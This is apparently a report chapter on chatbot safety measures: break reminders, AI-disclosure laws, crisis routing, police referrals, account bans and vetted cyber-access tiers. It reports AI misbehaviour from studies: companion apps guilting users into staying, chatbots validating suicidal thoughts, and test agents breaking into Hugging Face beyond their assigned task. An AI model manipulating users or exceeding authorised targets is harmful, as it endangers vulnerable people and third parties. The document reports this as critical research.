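The biggest difference between the three phone tests is whether users asked for the restraint. In the two with sizeable effects, people had set a limit or installed an app. TikTok's prompt appeared without users requesting it, as chatbot reminders do.

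### Break reminders in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025. Its post *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up that appears in long sessions and asks, "You’ve been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" According to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*, users had to select "Keep chatting" to continue, and OpenAI did not announce how often the message would appear. The other button in OpenAI's picture reads "This was helpful". Neither button is labelled as a way to end the session, although an easy way to leave was the most effective part of one sec.

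OpenAI has published no figures on whether the reminders shorten sessions, reduce total use or improve anyone's well-being. In its announcement, the company says it cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came for, but it also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. A reminder that led a user to stop for the night and come back the next day would satisfy both aims. That might be good for the user, but it would do little to reduce dependence.

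Some companion users quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) describe losing track of time, and others describe talking to a character when they should be asleep. A break reminder could plausibly help those who lose track of time, but it seems less likely to help those who already know it is late.

No chatbot company appears to have published a trial measuring how break reminders affect time spent or well-being. The closest field evidence comes from *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), which tested a different kind of warning. Its browser extension has a second AI model check each reply from ChatGPT or Claude. If the checker flags a possible problem, such as an invented fact or flattery, the extension doesn't block the reply but adds a small label under it, which the user can click for an explanation.

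Forty-five frequent chatbot users kept the warning tool installed for two weeks. It recorded its warnings without showing them in the first week, then displayed them in the second. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But they asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after only 10.8% of flagged replies in the second week, compared with 8.7% in the first, and the difference between each person's two weeks was not significant.

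Participants also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often while the warnings were visible. Different tasks in the two weeks may explain this, but several people gave another reason, that a reply without a warning felt safer to trust. The checker flagged more than four in ten replies, and on 100 test conversations its prompt agreed with human labels only 75% of the time on whether there was any problem, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a reply is sound.

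The conditions favoured the nudge, since the study lasted two weeks, leaving little time for boredom, and participants could earn up to $40 extra for rating the warnings. The study had no separate control group and was not designed to reduce time spent. It does show that asking users whether a reminder made them more aware is a misleading way to judge it.

### Reminders that the user is talking to an AI

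Several US states require chatbots to interrupt users with a reminder that they are talking to an AI. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and all twelve require providers to disclose this fact, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Most of these laws take effect in 2027, but New York's is already in force. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York Legislature, 2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

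According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island also require the notice every three hours for all users, while California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require the repeated notice only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require it every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) combines the notice with a break reminder. Adam's Law repeals that provision and relies on stronger measures, such as the parent-controlled settings.

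By Fang and colleagues' figures, the average user of a companion app spends only about twenty minutes a day on it, so a notice repeated after three hours will reach very few users, though they may be the ones legislators worry about most. These users are also the least likely to learn anything from the notice, because someone three hours into a conversation with a companion they created presumably knows it is an AI.

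Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, object to the reminders on these grounds and others. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument, which has several parts:

- People in relationships with chatbots generally know that the chatbot isn't human, and become attached anyway.
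- Some confide in it because it isn't human and won't judge or gossip. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder might increase it.
- An isolated person may feel lonelier on being told that their one source of support isn't a person.
- In the most extreme case, the reminder might encourage a suicidal user to think of leaving this reality to join the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message.

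The first point has good support. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) also found that some users gave emotional weight to conversations they knew were artificial. The attachment in the UK trial fits this finding. The other points are more speculative. They come from an opinion paper that reports no experiment in which reminders made anyone worse off. The researchers call for studies of when to send or pause reminders.

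Alex Bores, a New York legislator who backed the state's law on chatbot disclaimers, accepts that users know they are talking to AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025), he argues that people start treating the AI as human anyway, and that the disclaimer interrupts the process of becoming attached. If so, the disclaimer works as friction, and its wording hardly matters. A message about something else might work just as well, without reminding lonely users that they aren't talking to a person.

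A better argument for keeping some disclosure is that a few users really are confused, and the EUDAIMONIA test found that even the best-behaved models often fail to correct them. A fixed notice doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It should appear at the start of a conversation, before people have confided anything, and it takes only a second to read. Repeated notices are harder to justify, and a company that has to send them should avoid showing one while a user is in crisis. New York requires a notice "at least every three hours", so a company can send it a little early but can't skip it.

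### Apps that make it hard to leave

Some companion apps discourage breaks by pressuring users to stay when they try to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how six popular apps replied to 1,200 farewells. Five of the six apps used emotional tactics, which appeared in roughly four in ten replies. Some replies made the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret or a photo the user would miss, and some described the character grabbing the user's arm.

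The team then tested these tactics on people who were not already attached. Participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, were told they could leave, and received either a neutral reply to their goodbye or one of five manipulative ones, such as "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The most effective tactic produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye as the neutral reply. The multiple is this large partly because people did very little after a neutral reply. Those who stayed did so mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the pushier messages made people more inclined to abandon the app.

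A less blatant design can also add time. In a field experiment on an AI chat platform, *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) found that a persona built to relate to the user raised the number of sessions by about 7% and total time by about 11%. If a company adopted such a persona and then added a prompt as weak as TikTok's, use would still rise by more than 9%:

1.11 × 0.986 ≈ 1.09

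The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different products, but it suggests examining what keeps people in a conversation before adding a notice that invites them to leave. Rose's preference for removing an exposure over adding an intervention supports the same approach. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which is about teenagers, recommends that companions show no jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves, and that users be able to delete memories or quit without guilt.

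Training or a line in the system prompt can discourage a model from begging users to stay. The company can also filter the one or two replies that follow a goodbye, where the problem is concentrated and a false positive only makes the farewell blander. New York now restricts some of this conduct by law. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an October 2026 act that limits twelve kinds of companion feature for under-18s, including simulated emotions. In a memo, the act's sponsor complains of chatbots that act sad when young users put them aside.

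### Study modes

Education offers better evidence on what happens when a product makes the easy option harder to reach. A *study mode* is a tutoring mode like the one in ChatGPT's Study Hours. Its instructions are a behaviour norm, but whether it exists, who gets it and whether it is on by default are product choices.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested the idea with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and some with only their books. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had only their books. The hints prevented this harm, but pupils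 who had used the tutoring version still did only about as well as the group with books.

A Stanford review, described in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026), found that only 52 of 1,686 papers, about 3%, could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

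The Turkish pupils couldn't switch their tutor off during the lesson, so the trial is evidence for hints that pupils can't bypass. A study mode that they can leave with a tap may do much less. ChatGPT's teenage users can leave even the Study Hours that a parent sets. A default study mode would help pupils who want to learn and wouldn't think to change the setting, but those who want an essay finished quickly will turn it off.

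### A user who dismisses every prompt

Suppose a man talks to an AI companion from 11 p.m. to 3 a.m., five nights a week. Every hour a pop-up suggests a break, and he taps "Keep chatting" without reading it. More pop-ups will only make him dismiss them faster.

It matters why he dismisses the reminders. He may work evenings and sleep until noon, in which case the app has nothing to fix. He may be lonely and find the conversation better than lying awake. Or, like some participants in the UK trial, he may want the conversations more while liking them less, and regret them every morning. He taps the same button in each case, so the company can't tell which reason applies by counting taps.

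Longer delays would annoy all three. A hard limit would help the third man if he went to bed, but he could open another app instead, and the limit would needlessly restrict the other two. For adults, the phone experiment's approach of letting people bind themselves in advance has the best evidence. The app could ask the third man at noon, when he is tired and not in the middle of a conversation, whether he would like it to close at one o'clock that night. If he agrees, he should have to wait twenty minutes to override the limit. The shift worker would decline, and the app would not ask again.

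He might also decline, even if he regrets how he spends his nights. The company could still, without his agreement, stop the companion from messaging him first or pleading with him when he says goodnight.

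## Detecting users in crisis and sending them to help

Someone who writes that they intend to die tonight needs help immediately, unlike someone who regrets their late nights and has months to change a setting. Companies handle such messages with *crisis routing*, which means they detect signs of acute danger in a conversation and send the user to a safer response, a helpline or a person. Like any strategy that targets people at high risk, crisis routing can only help those the company identifies.

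### From a message to a phone call

Detection can work on a single message or on a longer history. A single message is enough when someone states their intention outright, but a longer history is needed to detect risk in a person who mentions giving away a pet on Monday and asks how to write a will on Thursday. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that some risks appear only as a pattern within a long conversation or across several.

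The company can then change which model answers. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI chose that model because it applied safety guidelines more consistently.

Showing a helpline banner is a simpler response. Anthropic runs a classifier on conversations in its Claude app. When the classifier flags a conversation, the app shows a banner with local helplines from ThroughLine, a company that keeps a verified list covering more than 170 countries. The triggers are deliberately broad and include reading or writing fiction about suicide and seeking advice on helping someone else. According to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, some users are also offered a safety plan, a short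 set of steps they write for themselves to follow when suicidal thoughts return.

The last steps bring in other people, starting with the company's own reviewers.

| Step | Model behaviour or product lever? | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by a classifier | Product | Little, if nothing follows |
| Switch to another model | Product, though the new model's reply is behaviour | A slower or more cautious answer |
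| The reply itself, including any helpline it names | Model behaviour | An awkward moment |
| Helpline card | Product | An irrelevant box on the screen |
| Human review | Product | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Message to a parent or chosen contact | Product | A frightened relative and a lost secret |
| Report to the police | Product | Officers at the door |

The overlap between the reply and the card is useful because the card appears even if the reply omits a helpline, and the model can respond to a hint that the classifier missed.

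### How many users show signs of distress

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, had outside clinicians review them, and estimated what share of its traffic matched. The head counts below are its percentages multiplied by the 800 million weekly users it had then and by the 1.2 billion it has now. The counts for now assume that the rates haven't changed, which is untested.

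| Sign | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million | Of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (extreme energy and grandiose ideas) | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

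OpenAI calls these figures initial estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. The categories overlap, so the share of users with at least one sign could be from 0.15% to 0.37%. The figures are based on what people write, not on diagnoses. They also can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, since people who were already distressed use it too.

Small measurement errors can greatly distort estimates of anything this rare. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, those mistakes would make up two-thirds of a measured rate of 0.15%. The company acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it doesn't say whether or how it corrected the estimates for them.

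The figures are also more than a year old. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a new count of 900 million weekly users but no new rates. Anthropic's account of its safeguards gives no rates.

### One correct flag in eight

A hypothetical service has a billion weekly users, 0.15% of whom are in danger. Its detector catches 90% of those in danger and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Only the 0.15% comes from real data.

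1,500,000 × 0.90 = 1,350,000 correct flags

998,500,000 × 0.01 = 9,985,000 false alarms

The detector flags about 11.3 million people, and roughly one in eight of them is in danger. It misses another 150,000 people who are in danger. To make half of the flags correct without missing more people, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.135%.

A rate of 1% per user is already demanding, because a classifier usually gets many chances to be wrong about the same person. Suppose it misjudges one harmless message in a thousand, and someone sends a hundred messages a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

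1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Holding this to 1% would require a classifier that misjudges only about one message in ten thousand.

Showing a helpline card is acceptable even when many of the people who see it are not in crisis, because most of those people will forget it within a minute. Switching to a more careful model is also acceptable, provided it still helps a novelist who was flagged by mistake to write their chapter.

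Human reviewers could not check all these flags. At five minutes each, 11.3 million flags would take about 944,000 hours a week, or the work of 23,600 full-time reviewers. The company needs a second automatic check first. If that check passed 80% of the true cases and 2% of the false alarms, 1.08 million true cases and 200,000 false ones would remain, and five flags in six would be correct. But the two checks together would miss 420,000 people in danger, and the remaining flags would still occupy almost 2,700 reviewers. The result would be worse if the same text, such as a realistic suicide note in a novel, fooled both checks. Reviewers can therefore see only the cases that look most severe, and a person who describes their despair quietly may never reach one.

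### How chatbots respond

Independent tests find that chatbots have become good at noticing a crisis and are less reliable about what to do next.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared three OpenAI models after users protested that the newer ones had lost the warmth of GPT-4o. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 emotional conversations of ten turns each, and every model went through each conversation five times. A language model then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy scores barely differed, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for the newer GPT-5-mini. Crisis detection rose from 8.41 to 9.20, while avoidance of harmful or overreaching advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The largest difference was in a conversation with a child who self-harms. GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, when the child was first disclosing the self-harm, while GPT-5-mini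 never fell below 7.8. However, only two of the 14 conversations were designed as crises, and the language model that scored the replies may share the tested models' blind spots.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations, each with its own checklist and with user messages that came from clinicians and crisis counsellors. The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria. Models almost never moralised, but the median model met only 46% of the criteria for calming the situation. Where a model had fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one step towards help in 35.3% of conversations, though most of those replies offered some other route to human help. The model offered no such route at any point in only 5.5% of these conversations.

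A chatbot's message can also include a referral and still be dangerous. In one exchange from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Grok 4.3 gave a simulated suicidal girl two crisis numbers and validated her suicidal thoughts in the same message, which would have passed a test that only checked for helpline numbers.

#### When the user says no

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. In each one, a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. The chatbots recommended help in their first reply 99.7% of the time, but they differed in how long they persisted. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude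 Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01.

| Chatbot | Replies urging outside help after a refusal | Replies asking about the user's safety after a refusal | Conversations with a new referral after the subject changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 96.7% | 11.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
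| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 76.0% |

It isn't obvious which of these is best. Gemini repeated the referral without asking whether the user was safe. Claude asked every time but stopped referring the user to help, and an earlier version told the user, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The chatbots that stopped making referrals soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's support, which is the opposite of what suicide-prevention courses teach. These courses train people to find out what is stopping someone from getting help, but only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked about that. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped making referrals sooner.

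In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) found that the open-weight model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite users to keep talking as signs of suicide risk accumulated. They warn that users may experience this as abandonment.

An on-screen card could ease the dilemma because it can stay visible after someone has refused it, so the model can keep asking about safety without repeating the number. Nepal and colleagues tested the models through an interface with no system prompt and no cards, so their results describe the models' behaviour but not everything an app user would see.

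The companies' own tests also suggest that models respond less reliably in longer conversations than to single messages. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.5's replies appropriate for 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in 86% of longer conversations. Perfect scores may not be attainable, because experts disagree about which replies are acceptable. Clinicians who assessed replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

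### After the referral

A helpline number helps only if someone uses it, and Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that many people don't follow through on offers of help. Only a minority of people who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide call it. Many people who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis never attend their follow-up appointments. Programmes that encourage people to seek help improve their attitudes towards it but, on average, don't make them more likely to seek it. People with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

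*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani and Nguyen, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. Many had no access to a professional or were afraid of burdening others. If a chatbot shows such a person a card with a stranger's number to call, it is directing them to the kind of contact they were avoiding. The paper concludes that a chatbot should prepare people to contact someone, for instance by helping them work out what to say.

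Helplines also have to answer. Suppose that the service with a billion users shows its card to all 11.3 million flagged people, and that 5% of those in danger and 0.1% of the others get in touch:

1,350,000 × 0.05 + 9,985,000 × 0.001 ≈ 77,500 contacts a week

At twenty minutes each, these contacts would occupy about 650 counsellors full-time, even with no gaps between calls. The world's helplines together might manage that, but the burden would be uneven because callers need someone who speaks their language and many will call at night. False alarms account for only 10,000 of the contacts because most people who don't need a helpline won't ring one.

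Knowing how many people call a helpline doesn't show whether they are better off afterwards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's posts report how often their models reply well, but not how many users contacted a helpline or what happened to them. A company could hardly withhold the card from half of its suicidal users to measure its effect. But it could randomly show each user one of two versions, such as a phone number or a button that opens a text chat with a counsellor, and ask the helplines how many people from each group reached someone.

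### Telling someone the user has chosen

Parents of linked teenagers can already receive alerts, though these have been unreliable in tests, as have the teen version's helpline referrals. In May 2026 OpenAI extended the idea to adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation themselves.
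3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that it is serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up and a suggestion to check in. It includes no quotations from the chat.

This arrangement deals with much of the privacy problem, because the user agreed to it while well and can cancel it at any time. Human review also keeps most false alarms from reaching the user's contact. But the arrangement covers only people who foresee a crisis and have somebody to name, so the loneliest users are the least likely to be protected. An hour may also be too long for someone who has already decided to harm themselves.

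### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that the company might refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

The weakness of that rule became clear after the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, because OpenAI had decided not to report the attacker's account. OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O’Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers examined it, and OpenAI banned it for breaking the usage policy but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral. The company discovered a second account when the attacker's name became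 public.

Detection and review both worked, but OpenAI failed in deciding what to do next. The ban removed a tool, but nobody outside the company learned the reason for it, and the attacker could continue elsewhere in ChatGPT. OpenAI had no intermediate response between closing an account and calling the police. Trusted Contact would not fill that gap today because it covers only self-harm.

O'Leary's letter describes more flexible criteria, which no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. It also states that OpenAI would report the same account if the company found it now. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The minister said OpenAI would re-examine old cases under the new standard, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that the company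 did not specifically confirm this.

Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told parents with linked accounts when it bans their teenager over violence, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. This is a sensible intermediate step, because a parent may know whether the threats were a joke and whether there is a gun in the house, and a mistaken notice does less damage than a mistaken police visit. Like the other parental alerts, though, it misses teenagers whose accounts aren't linked and could endanger a child with a violent parent.

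In October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 police referrals from July to September, which is about 15 a week, or one for every 78 million weekly users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that there was no earlier figure for comparison and that regular reports will begin in early 2027. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown of the referrals. Without knowing how many led the police to a real danger, nobody outside the company can tell whether 200 is too few or too many. OpenAI also planned to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. This would keep the model from feeding the fixation, but it might also cut off the only conversation in which anyone was trying to calm the person down.

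The courts may settle some of this. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes suits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled staff who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia has also sued, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that restricting who may use chatbots would leave the main gap unaddressed, because such restrictions don't specify what companies should do when they detect alarming behaviour.

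### Should companies report more?

The case for a lower threshold is that eight people died after the company had seen warning signs, and a phone call takes little effort. In many places therapists may or must break confidentiality when a patient seriously threatens someone, and people still go to them.

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes lowering the threshold for reporting users to police. Geist argues that monitoring what users write in private is a much greater intrusion than controlling what a chatbot tells them, and that the reporting duty could spread to email, text messages and stored documents. People might also face police investigations over something they never meant. Geist would instead make companies publish their criteria for referring users to police and report each year how many they refer.

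Base rates support Geist's position. Planned attacks are far rarer than suicidal thoughts. Suppose 120 of 1.2 billion users are planning one, and a review process catches 90% of them while wrongly reporting one other user in 100,000. The police would receive 108 real warnings and 12,000 false ones. A therapist who reports a patient has usually met them many times, but a reviewer has only the text. Tumbler Ridge also makes reporting look easier than it is, because the public has heard about the flagged account whose owner went on to kill, but not about those whose owners did nothing. That doesn't excuse the decision not to call the police in this case, when some staff who had read the messages wanted to.

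Fear of being reported may also stop people from confiding. If it led 5% of the 1.5 million people in danger to hide the danger, 75,000 a week would no longer see a helpline or receive a careful reply. OpenAI's separate rule for self-harm should limit this loss, but only if users know about it and believe it, and a frightened person is unlikely to read the policy first. The warning that Trusted Contact gives before it notifies anyone is a good model, because the user learns at that moment who might be contacted and what that person would be told.

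It is debatable whether displaying a crisis line's number fulfils a company's duty to a user in danger. A trained counsellor is better placed to help than a chatbot that might accidentally encourage self-harm. A company that profits from use also has an incentive to keep a suicidal person talking to the chatbot, and firmly directing them to human help partly guards against that incentive. But users have often come to the chatbot because the alternatives were closed, frightening or too expensive, and a referral may leave them with the same problem.

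California's SB 243 requires companion services to refer suicidal users to help and count the referrals. This rewards services for the first reply, which the 17 chatbots got right. It would be more useful to count how many people opened a chat with a helpline and how many received an answer within, say, five minutes. The helplines would have to supply the second number, and a company that sends them thousands of extra people a week should help pay for the staff who answer.

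## Usage policies, access tiers and account enforcement

OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account for breaking its *usage policy*, the rules an AI company sets for people who use its models. These rules cover what users are trying to do, and the company enforces them by acting on accounts, whereas a model behaviour norm applies to one reply at a time.

The difference between model refusals and usage policies matters most for requests that are harmless once but harmful in bulk. Suppose someone asks for a short message urging a retired nurse to vote for a candidate who promises more clinics. A volunteer could send it to a neighbour, while a campaign could order 40,000 variations and post them under invented names. As with phishing emails, a model strict enough to refuse the campaign would also have to refuse the volunteer. A usage policy can forbid the campaign's use and still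 allow the volunteer's, because the company can look at everything an account has asked for.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to produce social media content, some of it in the voices of invented Americans and Chinese immigrants. Their operators also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms and for help polishing internal work reports. These requests made the accounts' purpose much clearer than any single comment did.

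Behaviour norms can still stop users who reveal a harmful purpose. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. If this person had asked only for a few critical comments, the model would have had much less reason to refuse.

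### From a rule to a ban

Enforcement starts with detection. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two routes: automated systems and user reports. Other companies can also supply leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that a lead from WhatsApp started the investigation of a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams. Such leads help because a messaging service may hear from victims, while an AI company mostly sees draft messages.

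When Anthropic finds a violation, it may warn the user, suspend the account or close it. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service. A banned user can appeal by logging in to the closed account and filling in a form. Warnings suit people who didn't know the rule, and they do little damage when the company is wrong. They work badly against organised abusers because they reveal that the company has noticed them.

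### What ban statistics leave out

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months.

| Company and period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

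Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold in the latest period, and the company gives neither an explanation nor a breakdown by reason. The rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or one persistent spammer. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude has 245 million monthly users, so the latest total is about one ban for every 21 users. With a ratio that high, many of the banned accounts were probably opened in bulk rather than by ordinary users.

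Successful appeals rose even faster, from 1,700 to 42,000, or from 3% of appeals to almost 11%. If the people who didn't appeal would have won equally often, the number of wrongful bans would be:

11,400,000 × (42,000 ÷ 398,000) ≈ 1.2 million

That is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal than spammers do. But some innocent people give up, and reviewers can wrongly reject an appeal, so the true figure could be well above 42,000.

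OpenAI's figures are harder to use. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives counts of government requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 but no total of banned accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted between February 2024 and October 2025, but a network might contain a few accounts or thousands. OpenAI also files enforcement data under EU law, but a reader can't tell from a reported suspension whether anyone lost access. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these data classify warnings as suspensions and can count several actions against one piece of content.

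None of these numbers measures harm. The operation with the invented immigrants tried to stir up opposition to American data centres, but OpenAI considered its impact negligible (Wolens, 2026, *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*). Banning those accounts may have prevented almost no harm, while a single account that the company misjudges can belong to a killer. It would be more informative to publish how long banned accounts had been active, why the company banned them, and how many of their owners came back.

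### Access by payment, identity and vetting

Unlike a ban, which removes access after a violation, an access tier makes people qualify first. Payment shows only that someone can pay. An identity check establishes who they are, and vetting examines what they intend to do and whether they can prove it. Companies often combine these requirements. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* says individuals who want fewer restrictions on security work need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. They must also pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

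Cybersecurity became the main use of vetted access in 2026, because finding a software flaw helps both defenders and attackers. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that power, water and healthcare companies joined in June. Anthropic was holding back a general release because, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

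Anthropic later released a successor to Mythos Preview as Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for approved users. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* describes the two as the same underlying model, with the cyber safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. In October, Anthropic divided approved users into three tiers, and its *Cyber Verification Program* gives the conditions for each. In the table, a *red team* is a group that attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weak points.

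| Tier | Permitted work | What applicants must show | Most users allowed | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and the tools for them | An established testing team or firm, background checks, devices that the organisation controls | 75 | Two weeks |
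| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and work that the tier below blocks | 25 | None set |

Everyone in the programme must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic and the US government together review each application for the top tier.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defence and a Red tier for offensive testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. The ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. The same model completed 2.0% in the Blue tier, where OpenAI removes the filters around it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The model's own refusals were therefore the main barrier to these requests, and removing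 the filters made almost no difference. The test excludes the routine defensive work that the Blue tier is meant for, where removing the filters may help much more.

By November OpenAI had a stronger version, GPT-6 Cyber, which it initially offered only to selected customers in the Red tier. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that requests sent from customers' own software must come from approved networks by default. Vetting customers doesn't stop the model itself from attacking unauthorised targets. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only authorised targets. Without added safety instructions, it went beyond those targets in 0.07% of test runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

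#### Who is left out

Anthropic's programme excludes anyone on the free plan and limits individuals to the lowest tier, which admits independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. Admitting these volunteers matters because a few of them may maintain code that millions of people use. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old, so skilled testers who have just started a company must wait.

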